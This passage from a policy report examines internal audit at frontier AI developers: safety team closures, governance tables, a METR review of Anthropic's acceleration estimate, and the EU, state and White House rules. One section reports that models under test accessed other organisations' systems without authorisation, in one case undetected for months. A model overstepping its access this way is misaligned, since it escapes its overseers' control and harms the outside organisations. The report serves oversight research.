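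Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, plans for dealing with a dangerous capability go to internal councils for approval. Under Meta's framework of the same month, a leadership team makes the release decision with input from reviewers in several disciplines. In a draft that month, xAI said it intended to name a "risk owner" for each main area of danger. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have internal audit functions that report to board committees, as large listed companies normally do, but this does not show that their auditors examine tests for dangerous capabilities.

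In the table, "undisclosed" means the company's policy leaves the point open, and "unclear" means the answer is not established. In either case, the company may have the team in question.

| | First line: owns the risk | Second line: monitors and challenges | Who can stop a release | Third line: audits safety controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research and product teams, and the chief executive | Safety Advisory Group and safety teams | The chief executive, the board and its safety committee | Unclear |
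| Anthropic | Research and product teams, and the chief executive | Responsible Scaling Officer and safety teams | The chief executive and the officer, and in some cases the board and the Trust | Internal Audit covers financial controls, but its role in safety is unclear; who conducts the internal policy review is undisclosed |
| Google DeepMind | Model teams | Internal safety councils | Internal councils approve response plans; final authority unclear | Alphabet has internal audit; its role in AI safety is unclear |
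| Meta | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several disciplines | A leadership team | Meta has internal audit; its role in AI safety is unclear |
| xAI | Risk owners, under the 2025 draft | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The last column may soon change, because all five companies promised an internal checking team when they signed the September 2026 accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already let outsiders assess the AI agents they use internally, in a pilot published as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

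### The safety teams that closed

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders left. OpenAI said it wanted to integrate the work more closely with the rest of its research, and Fortune (2024) reported that the remaining members joined broader research efforts. Jan Leike, one of the departing leaders, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

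OpenAI's Superalignment team mostly did first-line work, developing methods for making future models safe. OpenAI may have lost useful research when it closed the team, but the closure did not remove a check on releases. Within ten days the company announced a new board committee on safety, which was closer to an oversight body than the team had been.

The AGI Readiness team did second-line work, advising OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that matches people at most tasks. The team closed in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned, and its members moved to other teams. Brundage wanted to publish more freely and thought neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry.

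In February 2026 OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team and called the move a routine reorganisation. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes the team as Superalignment's successor and its closure as part of a pattern. But Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team had seven employees and existed to promote the company's stated mission. That job does not fit any of the three lines, so closing the team probably did little to weaken OpenAI's checks.

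The more important changes came in July 2026, when OpenAI's safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product. Both could be right, because safety specialists who join a project early can prevent more problems but may find it harder to oppose a project they helped to shape.

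The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denies this, but it does not dispute that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks such as biology and cybersecurity. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether this change counts as disbanding the team. OpenAI told The Next Web that these staff all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The company called the change streamlining, while Leike accused it of ignoring safety in favour of products.

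OpenAI's Preparedness team was the clearest second-line body of the group, and its leadership had already been unstable. The newsletter Obsolete reported in April 2025 that the official in charge of catastrophic risk had stepped down. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run the team, but Scandinaro left the post after about five months to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

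Meta made a similar change in October 2025, when it cut jobs in the organisation that reviewed its products for privacy and other risks. That organisation, also a second-line function, had grown under the Federal Trade Commission's 2019 order. Meta said that automated checks could replace much of the manual review. Current and former employees had warned earlier that year that automation would miss serious harms.

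After xAI joined SpaceX in February 2026, a former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" there. Elon Musk, who runs the company, answered that safety was everyone's job and did not need a separate department. Under the three lines model, operating staff do own the risk, but other people have the separate job of checking, because otherwise each engineer would have to report on their own work.

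None of the teams that closed was an internal audit team. A company loses knowledge when it closes a research team, and its managers hear fewer objections when it breaks up a second-line team. An audit team could have told the board whether the closed teams' work was still being done. At OpenAI, for instance, auditors could have listed all of the Preparedness team's former tasks and checked whether each had a new owner with enough time to do it.

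### The testing incidents of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that models under test had reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino reported that Anthropic had found four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI's models reached another company's systems, and The Next Web reported that this went on for months before anyone noticed.

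An internal auditor would have had to examine the barrier between the test environment and the internet. The auditor would test its design by establishing which connections the environment allowed and who could change them, and its operation by checking records of outgoing traffic to see what the models had reached. The months of delay at OpenAI would need a separate audit, since either the monitoring did not produce an alert or nobody acted on it.

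It is also unclear how well Anthropic followed up on the first of its four cases. The first fix may have failed, or a thorough search after the first case may have turned up older ones. Auditors could find out by comparing the date of each case with the date of each fix. They would also need a list of all the company's test environments, because fixing one does not protect the others.

A safety team that sets up the environment in which it tests models owns the risk that a model will escape that environment, whatever the team's usual place in the three lines. If a model did escape, the team would be investigating its own mistake.

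Another failure at Anthropic would have been easier to catch. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that for 11 months the company did not run its bioweapon filters on chats with contractors who give feedback on its models. Auditors would have missed this if they had sampled only customers' conversations. If they had listed every route by which people reach a model and sent one test message through each, they would have found the gap, provided the filters were off for the whole contractor route.

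### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is reached if, for example, the company observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate and automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. The company then has further duties, including a full outside review if it has removed important information from the public version of its risk report.

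In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup factor of just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

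METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

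The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's best estimate for October was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic could therefore defend its public sentence as a best guess, but the sentence left out the uncertainty on a question where a higher answer would have hurt the company.

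An internal auditor would have had to compare the two versions before publication, ask who chose the public wording and why, and trace the central estimate back to the data. Directors were less likely to be misled than the public, since the policy requires the chief executive to share the underlying report with them. But they might not have noticed that the public version was worded more confidently than theirs.

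METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned the February report, criticised Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated the threshold by August. Auditors following up METR's review would also have checked whether Anthropic had improved the evidence.

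Anthropic has people who challenge its reports. Its Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed an earlier report on sabotage, which METR also assessed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The August report includes a review of one risk assessment written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Staff who study models can judge a technical argument well, but that alone does not make them an audit function.

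The terms of METR's reviews varied widely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. For the November work, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, examined internal data and took no payment. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the removal leaves the public unable to check the conclusion. An internal auditor could at least show such evidence to the directors.

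### Pressures on an auditor at these companies

Founders have unusual power at several of these companies. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters after the share offering. The Trust will elect a majority of the directors, so the founders could not simply vote out a board that protected a head of audit. However, Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Zuckerberg has even more power at Meta because he holds a majority of the votes.

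Anthropic has applied to list on Nasdaq, which has no internal audit rule. The company counts as a "controlled company" there, so it does not need a majority of independent directors. It still needs an independent audit committee, and a head of audit would naturally report to that committee.

A company that delays a model risks losing ground to competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. This may be realistic, but an auditor can hold managers only to what Anthropic has committed to do regardless of its rivals. Companies sometimes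 slow down despite competition, as OpenAI did with a model in August 2026 after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold.

Frequent rule changes also make audits harder. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so an auditor examining that period would first have to work out which version applied to each decision.

Movement between rivals shows how few qualified people there are. OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic, and John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024. An auditor may therefore be examining a former colleague or a future employer. Good audits of these subjects also take a lot of labour. METR used roughly 140 working days (equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks), mainly to answer one question about one company. The sample plan by Gomez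 and colleagues allows less than that for one audit of capability tests.

Employees' shares in their company create a conflict of interest. Anthropic's policy bars external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, but it sets no such rule for the Responsible Scaling Officer. Such a rule would be hard to set in an industry that pays people largely in shares, and a stake in the company's long-term success can also be a reason to prevent a disaster.

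Shares can also discourage people from speaking up after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists exposed them, and Anthropic's policy now rules out agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns. Neither change helps an auditor whose shares have not yet vested and who may have to give up several years' pay to resign in protest.

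## What AI laws and agreements now require

As of early December 2026, no AI law or agreement clearly requires a frontier developer to keep an internal audit team for its safety controls, but several come close. An EU code of practice describes such a team, and three US states have passed laws on how developers manage safety. Six companies have promised the White House that they will have an internal checking team, and OpenAI has an agreement with California about a safety committee on its board.

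| | Must an internal checking function exist? | Must it be independent? | May the company abolish it? | What follows if it does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Someone must give the board assurance; an internal audit team is one option | The Code sets no test of independence for internal auditors | Yes, but it may have to tell the EU's AI Office afterwards | It may lose a presumption of compliance; a fine requires a breach of the AI Act |
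| California SB 53 | No, but the company must publish and follow its internal governance practices | No | Yes, if it changes its published framework | A penalty of up to $1 million if it breaks its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, much as in California | No | Yes, much as in California | A penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, but an outside audit is compulsory from 2028 | Only the outside auditor | Yes | The outside auditor may criticise the gap |
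| White House accord | Yes, as a promise | Unstated, though the board committee above it must be | Nothing prevents it | No penalty |
| OpenAI's agreement with California | A board committee must exist, but no audit team | The chair may not sit on the board of OpenAI's business | It must give notice before changing the committee's powers | California can go to court |

### The EU Code of Practice

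The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. It largely lets the companies decide how to organise this work. Independent experts filled in the details in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act.

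Commitment 8 of the Code divides the work into four responsibilities. The last column of the table shows who would hold each one at a large company that wants the AI Office, which enforces the Act, to presume its arrangement is good enough.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risks | A board committee or another independent body |
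| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking on their work and assessing risks | An executive who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board or another independent body whether all this is adequate | Someone such as a head of internal audit, with an internal audit function "or equivalent" |

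This is the three lines model with the board on top. However, the Code weakens the third line, internal audit. Its list of the company levels that should share these responsibilities includes operating teams without qualification but internal audit only "if available", so a company that has never set up an audit team can leave that level empty.

The Code requires internal assurance in every case and external assurance "as appropriate", so a company without auditors must still find someone else to tell the board whether its processes are adequate. That person might be a safety researcher from another project, who could be competent but would still work for the executives whose processes they were judging.

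The presumption of compliance gives companies a reason to choose a proper audit team, because a company without the presumption has to persuade the AI Office that its own arrangement is suitable. But the words "or equivalent" let a company argue that something less than an audit team is enough, and a smaller company can qualify if its board periodically reviews the processes itself. The presumption covers only the division of responsibilities, and even full adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act.

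The condition on monitoring could affect OpenAI, which put safety and research under one vice-president in July 2026. If the executive responsible for monitoring under the Code also ran research, OpenAI could not rely on the presumption. It could make another executive responsible for monitoring, or try to convince the AI Office that its arrangement works just as well.

What counts as adequate assurance may also change. The Code calls for "appropriate" internal assurance and defines that word partly by what developers of such models accept as best practice. If most of them set up real audit teams, a company without one would find it harder to defend its arrangement, but an occasional review by the safety team could become the standard if they all settle for that.

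The Code's independence rules are much stricter for external evaluators than for employees. An external evaluator counts as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The Code sets no comparable test for internal auditors and no rule on who appoints, pays or dismisses the head of internal audit. It mentions "sufficient independence" for staff who assess risks, but only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

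Its duty on resources is better. The board must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to everyone with one of the four responsibilities, in amounts that suit the risks. Bank rules do not usually mention computing power, but an auditor at an AI developer may need a lot of it to rerun a test. A company whose models become more dangerous should therefore give its auditors more resources, even if it never promised them a particular budget.

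A signatory may close its audit team without seeking approval. Its safety framework must describe how the company allocates the four responsibilities, so the company would normally have to update the framework and record the reason in a list of changes. It must then give the AI Office the full text of the updated framework within five business days of approving the update, by which time the auditors may already have left. If the framework referred only to "senior staff" and not to the audit team, the company might not need to update it.

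At least once a year after releasing a model, a signatory must also assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed that framework. Internal audit would be well suited to this, but the Code does not specify who does it, so the people who run the framework could assess their own work. Signatories must send the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality, and keep records of their main risk decisions in case it asks for them. The office does not automatically receive internal audit reports.

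OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains Commitment 8. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it does.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, if necessary through experts it appoints. The office is part of the European Commission, which can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market.

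All these powers enforce the Act, and the Code is only a way of complying with it. If a signatory dissolved its audit team, the Commission could not fine it for that alone. It would have to show that the company no longer assessed or reduced its risks as the Act requires. The Commission can demand new safeguards only if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern that a model poses a systemic risk, and the lack of an auditor would rarely be enough to meet that test.

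### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure people carry it out. An audit team would meet this requirement, but so would a committee of managers or a signature from the head of safety.

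A company must follow its framework, so if it writes there that an independent team will audit its capability tests every quarter, the promise becomes legally binding. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if the audits stop. But the company can remove the promise by amending the framework, and then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. No official has to accept the justification. A cautious lawyer would probably advise against making the promise. The NRC's change control also protects only what an operator has promised, but the NRC must first accept the description.

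The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives audit findings some legal weight. If auditors have told the directors that staff skipped safety tests, the company can hardly claim in good faith that it always runs them. A company that expects bad findings might therefore prefer not to have auditors, although claiming compliance without checking would be risky.

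SB 53 protects individual auditors better than the audit function. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may not be punished for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. This would probably include an auditor who examines capability tests. The largest developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for such reports and pass them on to officers and directors at least every three months. But the protection covers specific reports, and a company could still close the whole audit team to save money.

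The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. If a 12-person audit team costs $6 million a year, one maximum penalty equals two months of the team's cost, so a company that cared only about money might choose to pay the penalty. In practice, bad publicity could cost the company more, especially if it were about to sell shares to the public.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators rewrote it to resemble California's law, so it also requires companies to publish a framework that covers internal governance but lets them choose the form. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The shorter deadline gives them a practical reason to detect control failures quickly, though a monitoring team would help more with that than an annual audit.

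New York put the office that oversees AI developers in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The department already requires larger financial companies to arrange independent audits of their cybersecurity, and it lets internal auditors do them if managers cannot influence the auditors' decisions. The department therefore has experience with such requirements, but it would probably need clearer authority from the legislature to impose an internal audit requirement on AI developers.

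Illinois took a different approach in SB 315, which requires large developers to have an external auditor examine them every year from 2028 and assess their internal controls. The law does not require an internal audit team, but it could make one worth having. In financial auditing, external auditors can use internal auditors' work if they judge those auditors competent and objective, which saves the company time and fees. A developer whose own team had tested the access system could give its external auditor a year of evidence.

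However, a company could treat the outside audit as a substitute for its own internal audit. An external auditor who assesses internal controls should at least ask who checks them during the rest of the year.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, the chip company, signed a document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The text in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

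- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and that stop it from accessing technical systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that ensures the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that any problems are fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they are operating as intended;
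- an independent board committee that oversees the work, receives reports from the other three layers and ensures that problems are fixed.

The second layer closely resembles internal audit. The team checks the controls instead of operating them, and the passage on the board committee refers to "internal and external auditors", presumably meaning this team and the outside firm. The main difference is that the team must ensure that problems are fixed. Internal auditors normally leave repairs to managers, because they would otherwise have to audit their own work later.

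The accord leaves out most of what makes such a team independent. It does not specify who appoints or dismisses the head of the team, how the team gets its budget, or which records the team may see. A company could keep its promise with three junior employees who report to the head of research and send the board a short summary twice a year.

The promises had no deadlines until 3 December, when the government's AI task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the White House then published. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have a board committee meet to review its compliance.

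The wording about the internal team has changed. In September its job was to make sure that the controls and monitoring worked, but the deadline is for a team "to monitor model safety". Checking that controls work is a third-line task, whereas monitoring model safety sounds like the work of a second-line safety team. It also closely resembles the accord's first layer, in which the company's controls monitor its models.

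The difference would have mattered at Anthropic during the 11 months when its bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' chats. A team watching the filters' alerts would have seen none from the contractors and might have found that reassuring, but checking the filters themselves should have revealed the gap.

The change may just be loose drafting, since the signed text has not changed and the deadlines come from a short statement on social media. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) describes the external auditor's job in the same way, as monitoring the safety of the models, which outside auditors do not normally do. Still, every signatory with a safety team could now claim to have met the deadline without forming anything new.

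Four weeks is also very little time to build an audit team, so a company without one will probably transfer people from its safety teams. Under the usual 12-month cooling-off rule, many of them could not audit their own field until the end of 2027. In January, it will be more telling whether the team still operates any controls, whom its head reports to and whether it may examine the safety team's work.

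The accord's terms are not legally enforceable. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Faisal reports that the White House described the deadlines as commitments the companies "will aim" to meet. The accord sets no penalties and no date by which an external audit must be finished. Basu (2026) summarised its terms as telling the companies to police themselves in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start".

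A company that broke its promise could still face legal consequences indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised an internal checking team it did not have might face a case. If a company includes the team in its California framework, it has to keep the team until it amends the framework. The signatories also accepted in the text that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so they would find it awkward to argue later that an internal team is an unreasonable burden.

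An industry body could give the promises more force. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton previously chaired the SEC, which oversees such organisations in the securities industry. Brokers generally have to join one, and it can fine or expel them. An AI body could require its members to conduct internal audits, but unless Congress made membership compulsory, a company could leave to avoid the requirement. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, have not even signed the accord.

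### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI began as a charity, and its nonprofit parent still controls the business. When the company restructured in 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The California Attorney General (2025) published the state's terms in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025.

Paragraphs 8 to 11 concern safety. On safety and security matters, the business's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an effective right of approval over the business's actions on safety. Its chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and cannot sit on the business's board, but may observe that board's meetings. The committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the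 release.

These are strong powers for a board committee, but the memorandum does not require any staff to check independently what executives report. OpenAI's committee could stop a release that relied on an outdated biological test, but only if somebody told it the test was outdated. The chair receives the information regularly shared with the board of the business, along with any extra safety information that board gets. If executives don't tell that board about a problem, the chair may not learn of it either.

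It is also unclear whether OpenAI could weaken the committee. Under paragraph 11, the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases, but the nonprofit must give the Attorney General advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, which implies that the nonprofit may make such changes. California could argue that the power to halt releases is protected and that the notice requirement covers only lesser changes. OpenAI could reply that it only has to give notice.

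The notice requirement for changes to the safety committee is also weak. Paragraph 19 requires at least 21 days' written notice of four kinds of change, such as a change of control or moving the headquarters out of California. Changes to the committee are not among them, so notice of those could be much shorter. The Attorney General can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to review those four kinds of change, but not changes to the committee. The nonprofit and the business could also amend the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, as long as they promptly send the state a copy.

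Even so, the agreement is firmer than the White House accord. Neither side can end it without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court can hear disputes. The agreement sets no penalty for a breach. The Attorney General relied on OpenAI's representations in agreeing not to object, and reserved all rights. If the committee lacked the promised powers, the state might reopen the question of whether the restructuring was lawful.

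California could obtain these terms because its attorney general supervises charities, including out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California. This power covers little of the rest of the industry. Google, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary companies, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a public purpose but is not a charity. Delaware law lets Anthropic's larger shareholders sue if the directors neglect that balance, but those shareholders may care more about profit.

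The timing also helped, because OpenAI wanted to restructure and the state could have obstructed it. Governments have similar leverage over other developers when they review a merger or negotiate a large contract, though they can ask only for conditions that fit the purpose of the review. Such opportunities are rare, and a company that needs nothing from the government can avoid them.

### State powers and their limits

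A state that wanted to go further would lack one of the main conditions for an effective mandate, a permit it can withdraw. California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to hold a licence to train or release a model. New York requires large developers to register, but this mainly serves to identify them. If a developer dissolved its audit team, these states could usually do no more than sue for a penalty.

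States could pass stricter laws, but Congress could override them. Federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all, which lawyers call pre-emption. Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to pre-empt state AI laws, and failed both times. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025) recounts that in May the House passed a bill containing an early version of a moratorium on state AI regulation, which was later removed, and that in November supporters tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill.

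In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the department has to convince judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. A state that required internal audits would have to expect such a challenge.

Proposals to pre-empt state AI laws often spare "generally applicable" laws, which treat AI like any other activity. Charity law would probably qualify, so OpenAI's agreement might survive a moratorium that ended SB 53. A state could also try to protect an audit requirement by applying it to all very large companies with dangerous technology, but this would cover chemical companies and many others, which would certainly object.

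Another difficulty is that many developers work in one state and are incorporated in another. Anthropic, for example, is based in California but incorporated in Delaware. Courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, meaning relations among the company, its directors and its shareholders. If California gave independent directors the sole power to dismiss the head of audit, Anthropic could argue that Delaware law governs the question. California could answer that it was regulating safety, as it does when it requires employers to run safety programmes. California could more easily defend a duty to employ qualified auditors and give them access to records than a rule on what the board may decide.

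### Free-speech objections

US developers may also challenge a law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts usually accept a duty to disclose plain facts about a product, but they are stricter when a law makes a company give its opinion on a disputed subject.

Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California are worrying for regulators. In August the court upheld a block on a requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children. It thought the requirement was probably unconstitutional, partly because it made companies give opinions on potential harms. In September it ruled for the social network X against a requirement that platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The reports on children would have gone to the state in confidence, so keeping a report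 from the public does not remove the constitutional objection.

An AI developer could make a similar argument against a law requiring its auditors to estimate the chance of a catastrophe and send the estimate to an official. The state would reply that a safety assessment of a commercial product differs from an opinion on hate speech. It might win, but a court could block the law for years before the case was decided.

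An internal audit requirement is easier to defend legally than most disclosure rules. A duty to employ auditors and give them access to logs mainly regulates conduct, and their reports go to the company's own directors. Most findings are also factual, such as whether a test was complete before staff started using a model. Legislators could reduce the legal risk further by having auditors test the company's controls against its own safety framework. The state would then not choose the words or the views, although it would still have to decide whether the framework was strict enough.

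### Proposals in Congress and the UK

Three bills in Congress would give the federal government some of the powers the states lack. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each bill would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would pre-empt stronger state laws, so a state could still require internal audit if Congress did not.

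The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan revised in November 2026, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. It relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would evaluate developers' work. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses them but adds a licensing regime, under which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

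Of the three, the MONITOR Act comes closest to setting a condition of operation. If developers had to hold a licence, Congress could make an independent audit team a term of the licence, and the regulator could refuse a company's next release until it had filled its empty audit posts. But a licence for each model would suit this requirement less well than a licence for the company, because the regulator would look at the audit team when a model came up for approval and might have no reason to look again for months.

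Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, the strongest bill. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before staff or customers use them. The evaluators would be there all the time, as internal auditors are, and a company could not dismiss them. But their main task would be to test models, so the company would still need someone to check whether its staff followed its procedures after the test.

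The draft would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The center might try to use this phrase to demand an audit team. But the phrase appears alongside limits on how quickly companies may increase their models' capabilities, so a court could well decide that it concerns human control of automated research. Since *Loper Bright*, the center could not expect judges to defer to its reading.

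Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three proposals is likely to pass in its present form, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced.

In the UK, a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* in November 2026. The committee can only make recommendations, and the government normally has two months to respond. If ministers wanted to require internal audit, they could borrow from the Senior Managers Regime for banks or from Licence Condition 36 for nuclear sites. Both depend on a permission that the company must hold. AI developers do not have one, so Parliament would have to create it or find another sanction. A British rule would most directly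 affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

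## A lasting internal audit condition for a frontier AI developer

No AI law in force requires a developer to keep an independent audit team and ask a regulator before weakening it. Legislators could base such a requirement on rules that banks, railways and nuclear plants already follow. They would first have to decide whether an internal team deserves legal protection and what it should examine.

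### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett starts from five problems in frontier AI development. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed. It is hard to stop a released model from causing harm. Models spread quickly because others copy, steal or publish them. Nobody has reliable methods for assessing the risks. Finally, judging by public information in 2024, developers mostly did not follow standard practice in risk governance, such as having a chief risk officer or a risk committee on the board.

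Internal audit helps most with the last two problems. Auditors can warn directors that a risk estimate rests on a bad method, though they can't make the model safer. For example, Schuett suggests that auditors use early test results to predict later ones. If the predictions fail, the directors have reason to trust the tests less. Auditors could also hire an outside team to attack the company's security, since a report by the research institute RAND suggested that developers could not keep out the most capable hackers.

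Schuett's example of a badly informed board is OpenAI's in November 2023. The directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information and even lied to them. Altman soon returned, and some of the directors had to resign. Schuett admits that it is hard to tell what an internal audit function would have changed, but the directors would at least have had a source of information that did not depend on Altman.

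The first limit Schuett concedes is that internal audit can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and auditors who found flaws in that work might have added weeks or months. Schuett replies that a delay can be in a company's own interest, citing the $100 billion in market value that Google's parent company lost after its chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. This is only partly convincing, because investors could see those mistakes but may never learn of a weak test for biological risks. A better reply is that a legal requirement would also slow competitors subject to the same law.

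Schuett also concedes that internal auditors could be captured and that internal audit depends on their ability. A law can make capture harder, but it can't ensure that auditors are perceptive.

Despite these limits, Schuett concludes that developers need internal audit and that governments should not rely on them to adopt it voluntarily, because companies should not "grade their own homework". Critics can raise the same objection to internal audit, since the audit team is part of the company it audits.

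### Whether external audit would be better

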